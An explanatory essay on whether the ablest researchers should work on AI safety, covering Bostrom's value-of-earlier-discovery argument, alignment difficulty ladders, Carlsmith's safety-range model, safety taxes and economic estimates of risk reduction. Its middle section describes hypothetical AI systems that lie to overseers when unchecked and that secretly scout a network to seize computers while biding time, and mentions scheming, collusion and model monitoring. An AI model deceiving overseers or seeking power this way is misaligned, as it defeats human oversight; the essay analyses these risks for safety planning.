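# Whether the most capable researchers should prioritise AI safety, and how safety progress affects the outcome of advanced AI

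## The claim that the ablest researchers should work on AI safety

AI safety research is technical work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained system), evaluation (testing what a system can and will do) and safeguards such as filters and monitors. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. Since the mid-2010s, several philosophers, AI researchers and career advisers have argued that more of the world's best scientists should work on safety. Some of them think almost nothing else those scientists could do matters as much.

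The argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It runs as follows:

1. Transformative AI may come soon.
2. Its outcome could be very good or catastrophic. One much-discussed catastrophe is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems.
3. Safety progress strongly affects which outcome we get. Safety progress is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for growth in our ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
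4. Capable researchers strongly affect safety progress.
5. Few other uses of their time matter as much.

If all five premises hold, the ablest researchers should work on AI safety. Two of the premises are causal links that need evidence. Premise 4 is the talent link, from capable people to faster safety research, and premise 3 is the outcome link, from faster safety research to a better result for the world. A researcher's contribution is the product of the two effects. Suppose one more researcher brings a useful set of methods forward by a month, and having them a month earlier lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. That reduction is the researcher's contribution, and it falls to zero if either link fails, for example because developers ignore the research. Someone could accept both links and still reject premise 5, because the same scientist might do more good in government.

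### Bostrom and the value of an earlier discovery

Much of this reasoning goes back to the last chapter, "Crunch time", of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The chapter opens with a jibe, which Bostrom credits to a colleague, that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner "was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't". Bostrom argues that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information sooner. If someone else would soon have solved the problem, the first solver has added little, however hard the problem was. Having a result earlier matters a great deal only when people use it at once or build on it in other urgent work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who quotes the passage at length in his blog post *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014), points out that Bostrom isn't calling the medallists'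 theorems unimportant.

In an invented example, a mathematician proves a theorem in 2027 that others would have proved in 2037. If nobody applies it or builds on it before 2037, the only benefit of her work is the satisfaction of knowing the theorem ten years sooner. In a second example, a safety researcher finds a reliable way to detect an AI system that hides its aims. The researcher finds it at the start of 2030, one year before anyone else would have. In the middle of 2030, a developer releases the first system able to escape human control. Without the researcher's work, the developer would not have had the test by then. If having it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, finding it a year earlier is worth one percent of everything at stake.

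The release has to fall inside the one-year gap, though. In 2029 neither researcher's test would exist yet, and by 2035 the world would have had it anyway (leaving aside any follow-up work that the earlier discovery sped up). Since nobody knows the date, what counts is the probability that it falls in the gap:

expected reduction in risk = (probability that the deadline falls in the gap) × (reduction if it does)

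If the date is equally likely to fall in any of twenty years, that gives 1/20 of a percentage point, or one chance in 2,000. If the range is only five years, it gives 1/5 of a point, or one in 500. Shorter forecasts therefore strengthen the case for safety research, unless the date is too soon for new work to produce useful results.

Bostrom also proposed postponing work on some timeless problems, those whose answers will be worth about as much in fifty years as now. Smarter successors, whether machines or enhanced humans, would answer them better than we can, so he suggested working in the meantime on making sure that we have competent successors at all.

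Bostrom's recommendation in *Superintelligence* was milder than the claim it inspired. In a footnote, he grants that some people should continue with pure mathematics and philosophy, and suggests only that some of the best minds might shift "at the margin". According to *Superintelligence 29* (2015), Katja Grace's summary for her online reading group on the book, his two leading candidates for priority are strategic analysis, especially the search for ideas that could overturn current priorities, and building up a body of capable supporters and donors. Technical safety research comes in a further list of things that might be cost-effective.

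Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, describes newer work in which Bostrom counts the lives lost while people wait for superintelligence, and finds that individual life expectancy is higher if it comes reasonably soon. One of the key variables is how fast safety research can reduce the risk. On that accounting, faster safety research has a second benefit, because it shortens the wait that prudence would otherwise require.

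### Häggström's reply, and what machines have since done to it

Häggström, who works at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, expected his colleagues to be angry, but he found Bostrom's view "wise and balanced". The best objection he could think of was that the value of mathematics lies in the process of discovery, and that ordinary humans need to go through it themselves. He rejected this as arbitrary. An audience may care whether a human wrote a song, but almost no one except professional mathematicians can enjoy the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and taxpayers are unlikely to fund mathematics for mathematicians' pleasure.

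A reader commenting under the post raised an objection that is harder to dismiss. Useful results depend on many older ones, and nobody can say in advance which of those will be needed by a certain time. Google's original ranking of web pages drew on a theorem about a century old. The reader argued that proving the theorem fifty years later would have done no harm, but proving it two hundred years later would have. Häggström conceded the difficulty and answered that scientists choose problems under uncertainty anyway, so they may as well choose as wisely as they can. That seems right, and it suits safety research better than most fields because the reason for urgency there is explicit. He added that he was asking only for a larger share of AI research to go to safety, not for a general push on AI research.

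The competent successors were hypothetical in 2014 but are less so now. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that AI models have solved major mathematical problems, and that she did not believe it until she saw it herself at the end of July. In another issue of his newsletter, Clark reports that an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about the limits of quantum computing, on the third day of a run, and that proof-checking software accepted the result. Häggström has updated his views in response to the evidence. In *A paradigm shift in mathematics* he expects AI to transform mathematical research with little delay, and in *On chess and mathematics* he wonders whether he and his colleagues will still have jobs in late 2028.

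This strengthens Bostrom's case for postponing timeless problems. In the invented example, if a machine would have proved the theorem in 2029, the mathematician's work brings the proof forward by only two years instead of ten. But the same reasoning applies to any safety problem that machines could solve before the deadline, so it favours the safety work that must be done before we can trust machines with the rest.

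### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep-learning group Google Brain and was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, did not think AI safety was urgent. He told the journalist Alexis Madrigal, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to work productively on either now. He repeated the comparison a year later, as Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

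Ng claimed both that the danger was remote and that early work on it would be wasted. One member of Grace's reading group thought the second claim somewhat reasonable for technical work but saw a flaw in the Mars analogy. Overcrowding on Mars would be easy to notice, but the point at which safety work becomes feasible might not be, and it could come too late for the work to help. The same reader suggested that sceptics name in advance a test result or a shift in expert opinion that would change their minds.

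Ng's estimates have shortened considerably. In 2015 he spoke of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years before some AI might turn evil. In February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, he said artificial general intelligence (AGI) was decades away. He defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. He also no longer treats safety work as premature. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) quotes him as saying there is "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems". He compares the task to aviation, where engineers made aircraft safe by finding and fixing one fault after another.

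Ng has not changed his mind about extinction. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that companies stoke such fears for publicity and to shape regulation. It also reports that in 2023 he put the odds of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century, which amounts to 800 expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, as NDTV Profit also notes, which amounts to more than 800 million expected deaths. The two men could agree on every technical question about how to control AI systems and still disagree about whether the ablest researchers should drop other work to focus on safety. Premise 5 is very hard to defend at Ng's odds if future generations are not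 counted.

### From a call for talent to career advice

In a spring 2023 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer and researcher on AI, argued that hardly anyone was working seriously on the central difficulty of alignment. He guessed that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with 100,000 people in capability research. The difficulty, as he described it, is that developers train AI systems by having people judge their outputs, and people will not be able to judge the outputs of systems that outperform them. If such a system proposed a business plan too complex for anyone to follow, nobody could tell whether the plan broke the law, so developers could not penalise the violation in training.

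Aschenbrenner thought alignment was solvable and attributed the lack of progress to how little effort had gone into it. He doubted that abstract mathematics would solve it, because progress in deep learning had come from experiment. He therefore wanted the best machine-learning researchers to work on it, in projects on the scale of the American crash programme for covid vaccines, whereas Bostrom had addressed mathematicians and philosophers. Which researchers count as "ablest" depends on what kind of problem alignment turns out to be.

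One commenter replied that aligning AI with humanity as a whole may be impossible because people's values conflict, and that a visible effort to do so could reassure companies and lead them to develop AI faster. If so, more talented researchers working on safety would make the outcome worse. Others answered that the commenter had set the target too high, and that a system that reliably did what one ordinary, decent person wanted would be good enough to avoid the worst outcomes.

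Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good. In a May interview with Qureshi (2026), he still ranks misalignment and loss of control as probably the most important and neglected risks, and says more technical researchers would be welcome. But the organisations he surveys often report shortages of managers, recruiters and accountants, and he also sees large gaps in communications and government. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has about thirty promising projects but only enough staff to start one or two a quarter. Todd plans for three timelines, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and advises people to weigh them against their career stage, since a senior official already has influence that a new graduate would need years to build.

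The deadline in Bostrom's title has become easier to take seriously. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 overview, describes capabilities as still growing exponentially and alignment as improving too slowly to match the rising stakes. Todd cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, the author of *Import AI*, who estimates a 60 per cent chance that AI systems will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. But the philosopher Toby Ord, who also wants preparation to start now, told Robert Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

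### What one more researcher adds

Able researchers are already moving into AI, though not necessarily into safety. *AI in mathematics 2026 from assistant to top researcher* (2026), by a postdoctoral mathematician in Madrid, reports that a Fields medallist left academia for OpenAI on the day he won the medal. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes leading mathematicians who join OpenAI without having given five minutes' thought to the risk of extinction. A mathematician at an AI company may do safety research, capability research or work that serves both, and the argument that the ablest researchers should work on safety supports such a move only to the extent that it advances safety.

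How much safety gains depends on marginal value, the difference made by one more researcher or one more dollar, which can differ from the average. Suppose a hundred researchers together produce results worth 1,000 units, an average of ten each. The next recruit may add only two because others have taken the best problems, or thirty if she has a skill the others need but lack. So someone can consistently think that safety research is the most important work in the world and that the next person should do something else.

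Replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the work anyway, lowers the figure further. If a laboratory would otherwise have hired a runner-up who is nine-tenths as good, the successful candidate adds the missing tenth, plus whatever the runner-up now achieves elsewhere. Häggström found that this reasoning leads to a puzzle. Two groups announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a problem in probability theory, on the same day. If the proof would have taken another ten years without either group, then neither sped it up, since the other had it anyway, yet together they brought it forward by a decade. The puzzle is less troubling for someone deciding what to work on, because they can't know whether a rival will succeed. If the rival has an even chance, a group that is sure to succeed can expect to bring the proof forward by five years. Duplicated effort is worth more when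 each attempt is likely to fail, as may well be true of the hardest problems in alignment.

A person has a comparative advantage in the task they do best relative to the other people available. Suppose one scientist could produce ten units of safety research or ten of policy work in a year, a colleague could produce six of research or two of policy, and every unit is worth the same. The first scientist is better at both, but together they produce sixteen units if she does the policy work and her colleague does the research, and only twelve if they swap. In this case, the abler researcher should do the policy work and leave the research to her colleague.

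## How progress in safety research could change the outcome

Faster safety research improves the outcome only if there are situations where people would succeed with the research and fail without it. How likely such a situation is depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, how fast capabilities grow, and whether developers are able to use what researchers find. Several writers have drawn diagrams of how these factors interact. Nobody has measured the quantities on the axes, so the diagrams can't prove that faster research improves the outcome, but they show what would have to be true for it to do so.

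### How hard alignment might be

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a chart of how hard alignment might be. Its horizontal axis runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs NP" to "impossible". (P versus NP is an open question in computer science about whether every problem whose answer can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.) Olah drew curves for different schools of opinion. Each curve is a difficulty distribution, which shows how likely a school thinks each level of difficulty is. *How hard a problem is alignment* describes Anthropic's curve as having its main peak between the steam engine and Apollo and a smaller one near "impossible".

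Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the same range into three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI system does much of the rating. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly cleverer than people, so nobody should build one.

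Anthropic expects safety research to matter most in intermediate scenarios. In optimistic scenarios, catastrophic failure is unlikely anyway, and in pessimistic ones research can't prevent it, though it can supply evidence that would justify stopping AI development. A pessimistic scenario might look just like an optimistic one until someone builds a very powerful system, so Anthropic wants better ways to tell how safe a system is as well as better ways to make it safe.

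*How hard a problem is alignment*, written in early 2026, tries to quantify Olah's axis in person-years of work, mostly using rough estimates from language models. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between about 1700 and 1900. Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about three and a half million. Alignment has had between 3,600 and 27,000 so far, and the paper's guess is that the job is 10 to 20 per cent done. With 10,000 as a middle figure, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, more than steam-engine safety and far less than rocketry.

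P versus NP doesn't fit this ordering, because mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it, and one guess for the total is no more than 60,000. So beyond Apollo, the axis measures how much a problem needs a new way of thinking rather than how much work it takes. A government can't get that new way of thinking by adding money and staff. An Apollo-sized alignment problem would need many competent people, while one like P versus NP would need the few who might find the missing idea. Exceptional ability may therefore matter most at the levels of difficulty where success is least likely.

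Evidence from current systems doesn't settle where alignment lies on the chart. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger calls most current language models pretty well aligned. He thinks alignment is at the trivial or steam engine level of difficulty if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect. But he argues that it could still be at the Apollo level, because the hard parts had not yet come up. People could still read what a model had done and judge it. The misaligned models researchers had found mostly wrote out their bad reasoning openly. Developers had also done little training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit, which could reward a system for gathering money and influence.

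At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated a 20 to 25 per cent chance that such long-horizon training would cause a catastrophic problem, and a 5 to 10 per cent chance that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would do so. He has since cut his pre-training estimate to between 1 and 5 per cent, but long-horizon training still worries him most. Good behaviour so far is evidence against some of the old fears but provides little evidence about the one he considers most serious.

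### Which methods would be enough

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* divides Olah's axis into levels, each a hypothesis about which technique would be enough to align transformative AI.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special: systems take instructions in their common-sense meaning |
| 2 | Careful RLHF across a wide range of situations |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, with AI feedback to cover cases that human raters miss |
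| 4 | Scalable oversight: methods that let people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that aligned AI systems help to research and improve |
| 6 | Oversight with interpretability tools that detect signs of deception inside the system |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory that explains in advance how systems will generalise, because experiments come too late |
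| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible |

The ladder has two breaks. The first is above level 3, where good behaviour is no longer enough. A system that understands its situation and earns perfect marks from human raters has probably learned to predict what they will approve of, which is different from doing what they want. The second is above level 7, where systems suddenly become so much better at planning that they can evade every earlier method. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares calls this a sharp left turn.

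*How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a 2024 follow-up, illustrates the middle levels with imaginary systems. At level 4 or 5, an assistant answers accurately whenever someone can check. When a user asks about an economic policy that no expert can analyse, it gives the answer its overseer would like to hear, because nobody will discover the lie in time to penalise it. At level 6, a program schedules factory work very well while secretly studying the factory's network for a way to seize more computers. It passes up small chances to cheat and waits until it is sure of success. Better supervision of behaviour would catch the assistant. The scheduler behaves well until it tries to seize the computers, so researchers would have to examine its internal workings to catch it.

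The value of research depends on the level of the ladder. At levels 1 to 3, the work resembles ordinary debugging. Quick patches usually hold if developers apply them consistently, and the main dangers are carelessness and misuse. At levels 4 to 7, the outcome depends on new methods. At levels 8 to 10, progress may be an illusion. The follow-up describes a hypothetical company that spends years preventing deception in every system up to human level, then applies the same methods to its next system, which has learned to deceive in more sophisticated ways.

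Research that falls short of the required level can do harm. A method that is too weak still makes a system look aligned, and often makes it more useful and easier to sell. *Ten Levels* attributes a familiar complaint in the field to this problem: "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities." Because the required level is unknown, nobody can tell which work is counterproductive. Given this uncertainty, Olah supported any method that goes beyond what researchers are already doing, reduces the risk in some scenarios, and would otherwise not be pursued.

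The ladder's ordering is its author's personal judgement. The steps are unequal, and the author suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. Interpretability may turn out to be easier than the oversight methods below it. The required level may also rise as systems improve. In 2023 the author thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, needed methods from level 2 or 3 and that its successor might need level 5. Researchers would then have to keep the methods ahead of what the newest systems require.

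### Keeping the capability frontier inside the safety range

Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, builds a model around this race. He separates what nature sets from what people control. Nature sets the "problem profile", for example which kinds of training make a system scheme against its developers, or how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping a system's reasoning readable. People control their own competence, which he describes as the range of problem profiles that they would survive. The chance of avoiding failure is a sum over all the profiles that we might face:

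chance of avoiding failure = sum of (probability of the profile) × (chance of avoiding failure if we face it)

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of avoiding failure. In "victory", people get the main benefits of superintelligent AI without loss of control. In a "costly non-failure", they avoid loss of control by giving up some of those benefits.

The model treats AI capability as a single line. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range ends at the most powerful system that it could build and use safely. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Three factors help to keep it there:

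- Safety progress extends the range and makes it cheaper to build a given level of capability safely. Researchers can achieve it by shaping what a system is motivated to do, by limiting its options for misbehaving, or by making the outside world harder to attack.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to measure and forecast how dangerous a system or a development step is. It tells developers where the frontier and the edge of the range are.
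- Capability restraint is the ability to slow, steer or stop AI development when safety requires it.

Carlsmith compares developing AI safely to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a torch that reveals it, and restraint is the willingness to stand still until the way is clear. Better safeguards do little if developers can't see the risks or won't wait. AI safety research includes risk evaluation, so a researcher who never improves a safeguard can still prevent a disaster by showing a developer that its next system is outside the range it can handle safely. This works only if the developer then stops, which takes restraint. Carlsmith has since written a separate essay on restraint, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

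Keeping advanced AI safe is harder when more developers are building it. One company may stay well within the range of capabilities it can handle safely while a less careful rival exceeds its own, and fear of the rival tempts the first company to take more risk. How much a safety discovery improves the outcome therefore depends partly on who can use it. Openly published research can extend every developer's safe range, but a technique that one company keeps to itself extends only that company's.

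The sum also guides the choice of research. Carlsmith wants people to work where effort raises the total most, which may mean leaving the worst cases alone. If the field insisted on mathematical proof of safety, it could neglect cruder methods that would save us on many of the more likely profiles. He still finds it disturbingly plausible that the problem is extremely hard, and he dislikes strategies that amount to accepting death if it is.

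He presents this as a toy model, and the positions of the lines in his diagram are only illustrative. Real capability has many dimensions, risk comes in degrees, and a developer that could build a system safely may still choose to build it unsafely. Someone who thinks AI is safe by default might draw the safety range with no upper limit, in which case safety progress would make no difference.

### What safety costs

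A developer inside its safety range still has to spend money or time to stay there. The safety tax is the extra cost or delay of building a system safely rather than as fast as possible. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) lets this tax vary with capability. He measures investment in safety and in capability in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months, and treats the tax as the ratio of safety investment to capability investment. If developers have put $10 billion into capability and need $1 billion of safety work to match that capability, the tax is 10 per cent.

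How the tax changes depends on the kind of problem. Engineers have solved some problems permanently, or nearly so. For example, error-correcting codes repair noisy signals, and every new device can use them with little overhead. In computer security, each advance in computing opens new routes for attack, so the defenders never finish. Cotton-Barratt thinks most technologies involve both kinds of problem.

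He expects the tax to start low, rise to a peak and then settle. Weak systems need little protection. A mature technology needs only routine, known precautions, because researchers have nothing important left to discover. In between, developers have to pay for both the precautions and the research to find them. He thinks the tax for AI will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He ranks the height of the peak as the most important factor in whether developers can coordinate to pay, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and where the tax settles. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 per cent should cause little trouble, but developers would need very serious coordination if safety ever required a thousand times the investment in capability.

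An invented example shows how research can lower the peak. Suppose that at the peak a developer has spent $10 billion on capability and needs $8 billion of safety work to match, of which $5 billion is unfinished research and $3 billion is the cost of applying the results. The outstanding safety bill is 80 per cent of its capability spending. If other researchers have already done the research and published it, the developer has to spend only $3 billion, or 30 per cent. If they have also found a method that costs half as much to apply, the bill falls to 15 per cent. A developer under pressure from rivals might pay 15 per cent but refuse to pay 80. Extra researchers can't always get the work done earlier, though. Cotton-Barratt notes that some safety work may only be possible once systems reach a certain level, and some may take time to think through.

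*Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two responses that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes. One is to pay the tax, which people can support by persuading developers or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, for example by making existing algorithms easier to align. Talented people can help with either, but only the second is a task for technical researchers.

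The tax on an existing model is measurable in principle. Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's safety team, proposed counting the extra computation that a more aligned model needs to match the performance of a less aligned one. If the more aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30 per cent. (Leike gave 40 per cent for the second case until a reader pointed out that the first answer requires no extra computation.) No such measurement exists for systems that nobody has built, and the peak depends on those systems.

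The average safety tax could stay small even if the strongest safeguards are expensive. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving costly, specialised agents for the fewer than 1 per cent of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If a very safe system costs twenty times as much to run and handles one task in a hundred, the total cost rises by only 19 per cent. The saving depends on recognising the dangerous tasks beforehand. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further, arguing that training for alignment can make a model more useful overall. A commenter objected that training only for helpfulness, without regard to harm, would probably make it more useful still, so the tax can't fall below zero.

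### The slopes of alignment and capability

The graphs in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* show computer scientist Boaz Barak's intuitions about early 2026. In his view, more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, but the stakes are rising faster than alignment is improving. If he is right, danger could grow even as safety research keeps producing good results. Barak describes his own work as increasing the slope of the "alignment line".

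Whether alignment progress is linear or exponential matters as much as how fast it is. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the level of alignment we need is 10 today and doubles every year, while the level we have is 40 and rises by 10 a year. The level we need overtakes the level we have after about two years and nine months. If an influx of talented researchers doubles the rate of progress to 20 a year, this happens about eight months later. If researchers instead find a way to make alignment double every year too, it never happens. Faster linear progress delays the shortfall, which may be decisive if a deadline falls within those eight months or if people use them to prepare, but preventing it permanently requires a different kind of growth.

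Barak wants methods that turn more computing power into better honesty, better monitoring and closer adherence to what people intend, and he expects to reach them through many rounds of experiment rather than one clever idea. If he is right, the field needs people who can run and interpret large numbers of experiments, and a lone genius would help less than if alignment were a problem like P versus NP. He also doubts that developers can leave this work to AI systems, partly because people will put those systems to increasingly risky uses in the meantime.

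Barak and Hubinger disagree about where AI is on the curve. Barak thinks that AI has arguably passed the point where reliable human supervision could keep it safe, and that alignment has kept improving regardless. He calls this perhaps the best news about AI safety so far, and links it to the absence of much scheming or collusion, which lets developers use models to monitor other models. A few months earlier, Hubinger had written that people could still judge models' work directly and that the real test had not begun. They differ partly over what counts as supervision, since Hubinger grants that people already need AI help to read very long records of a model's work. But they would also draw different lessons from the same good results, because on Barak's reading alignment has already passed part of the test that Hubinger is still waiting for.

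### A worked example

Olah's five levels of difficulty can stand in for Carlsmith's problem profiles. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that methods already in use, or sure to arrive in time, can handle only the two easiest cases, and that further research then solves the Apollo case.

| Difficulty | Probability | Methods suffice before? | Methods suffice after? |
|---|---|---|---|
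| Trivial | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Steam engine | 35% | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo | 30% | No | Yes |
| P vs NP | 15% | No | No |
| Impossible | 5% | No | No |
| Chance of success | | 50% | 80% |

The research raises the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent if developers use it. If the chance that they use it is 70 per cent, the gain is 30 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points, and the chance of success rises to 71 per cent. Existing methods are enough in 50 per cent of cases, and even the new ones fail in 20 per cent. In the other 30 per cent, the new methods solve the problem, but success depends on whether developers use them. Developers use them in 21 per cent of all cases and ignore them in 9 per cent.

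The table optimistically assumes that developers always use the easier methods. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that easy alignment could still end in extinction, because a company might rush ahead of a competitor without doing the work, or its methods might need adjusting for a new system that gives it no second chance. Hubinger thinks developers can handle the steam-engine case. If they are less reliable than he thinks, and adoption is 70 per cent in that case too, the chance of success is 39.5 per cent before the research and 60.5 per cent after it. The gain is still 21 points, but the risk is much higher than in the table.

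Adoption also depends on the safety tax. Suppose the tax on the Apollo solution is so high that developers would adopt it in only 40 per cent of possible cases, so that it adds 12 points. If later research lowers the tax enough to raise that figure to 90 per cent, the gain becomes 27 points. Lowering the tax then adds 15 points, more than the 12 from finding the solution, although the original discovery would probably receive more recognition.

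Safety research might help even if alignment is as hard as P versus NP or impossible. If research showed this convincingly, and the evidence had a one-in-four chance of making the world stop in time, the probability of avoiding failure would rise by 5 percentage points, though stopping would require sacrifices. Whether evidence could influence governments and companies that much is a political question.

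The 21-point gain in the example also depends on nobody else finding the solution in time. If the existing field already had an even chance of solving the Apollo case before the deadline, the gain would halve to 10.5 points. A single researcher adds far less. Someone who raises the chance of a timely solution by one in 10,000 lowers the risk by 0.0001 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about one chance in 48,000. Even such a small reduction matters enormously if everyone alive is at risk.

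The result depends heavily on the 30 per cent for Apollo, which is not based on an experiment. An optimist who thinks we will probably be fine without the research might put 90 per cent on the two easiest cases, leaving 10 per cent for Apollo. A pessimist who puts 90 per cent on the two hardest cases, thinking the research will probably fail, also has 10 per cent left. With 70 per cent adoption, both should expect the research to add 7 percentage points, a third of the gain in the example.

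## Models of how much safety research is worth

The gains in the worked example were reductions in risk, measured in percentage points. To decide how much money or talent to give up for them, we need to put a value on each point. Economists have tried to estimate that value for society as a whole, starting from what people already pay to avoid dying. Others have estimated what one additional researcher contributes, which is more directly relevant to a scientist choosing a career.

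### What society should pay

During the covid pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much it would be worth spending to reduce existential risk from AI if we valued avoiding death similarly. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

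How much society should actually spend depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. A short formula multiplies three factors:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption and is about 180 for the average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

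In the fuller version of the model, catastrophe can strike only once, at the end of ten years. Without any spending its probability is 1 per cent, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that. Each year's worth of GDP halves the removable part that is left:

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(years' worth of GDP spent)

In this baseline, which counts only people alive today, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, leaving a risk of 0.67 per cent. If society also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

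Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also drew them at random ten million times, with the risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs. In 33 per cent of runs, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did too little to reduce it.

These shares look too high for the model's own inputs. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equations seem to include ten years of spending in the fall in risk, but only one year of sacrifice in the cost. If the cost covers all ten years, spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, the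 best share is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Heavy spending is therefore still justified for anyone who puts the risk at several per cent, but not at the 1 per cent baseline.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) estimate the value of eliminating the risk altogether, without modelling how effective safety research is. In their model, a planner acting for humanity compares two futures of AI-driven abundance. One is safe. In the other, an AI system that people can no longer correct has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction immediately and a further 1 per cent chance of causing it fifty years later. The planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, for the safe future. If the economy grows by 30 per cent a year and the planner discounts future welfare at 3 per cent, the figure is 25 per cent.

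The sacrifice is so large because extinction would destroy a future that is growing very fast. These figures assume logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. For the immediate risk alone, the fraction of consumption worth giving up is then

w = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g/r))

where p is the probability of extinction, g the growth rate and r the discount rate. C is today's consumption relative to the level at which life is no better than death. With p = 0.01, g/r = 10 and ln C = 10.8, this gives 19 per cent, and the delayed risk accounts for the rest of the 25.

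The published results imply a value of 10.8 for ln C, which is generous. At that value, life would remain worth living on one 47,000th of today's consumption, and a year of life is worth almost eleven years' consumption. Jones values the remaining forty years of an average American's life at 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 for each year of life. The planner would still pay a lot with that figure, although the 25 per cent falls to 19, and the lowest of the published results for the 1 per cent risks falls from 12 per cent to 6.

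Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing alarmingly little in safety and alignment research. Their calculation supports this only if the money would buy safety, since people can be willing to pay a quarter of their consumption for it even if spending more wouldn't provide it. The field would also have to be able to use the money. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, or some $260 million for each of the roughly 1,100 people in the field, by one count. Spending on that scale would have to go largely on attracting and training people, or on computers.

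### How a company divides its computing power

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models one AI company over the eighteen months between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top human experts. In the baseline, the company runs at full speed and puts 50 per cent of its computing power into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. The model's probability of catastrophe, defined as loss of control, is 75 per cent in this baseline.

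Part of the danger comes from operating a system at a given level of capability and grows with the months the company spends there. The rest comes from each step up in capability, however fast the company takes it. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces both parts by the same proportion:

danger per month = (danger from operating + danger from advancing) × e^(−safety knowledge)

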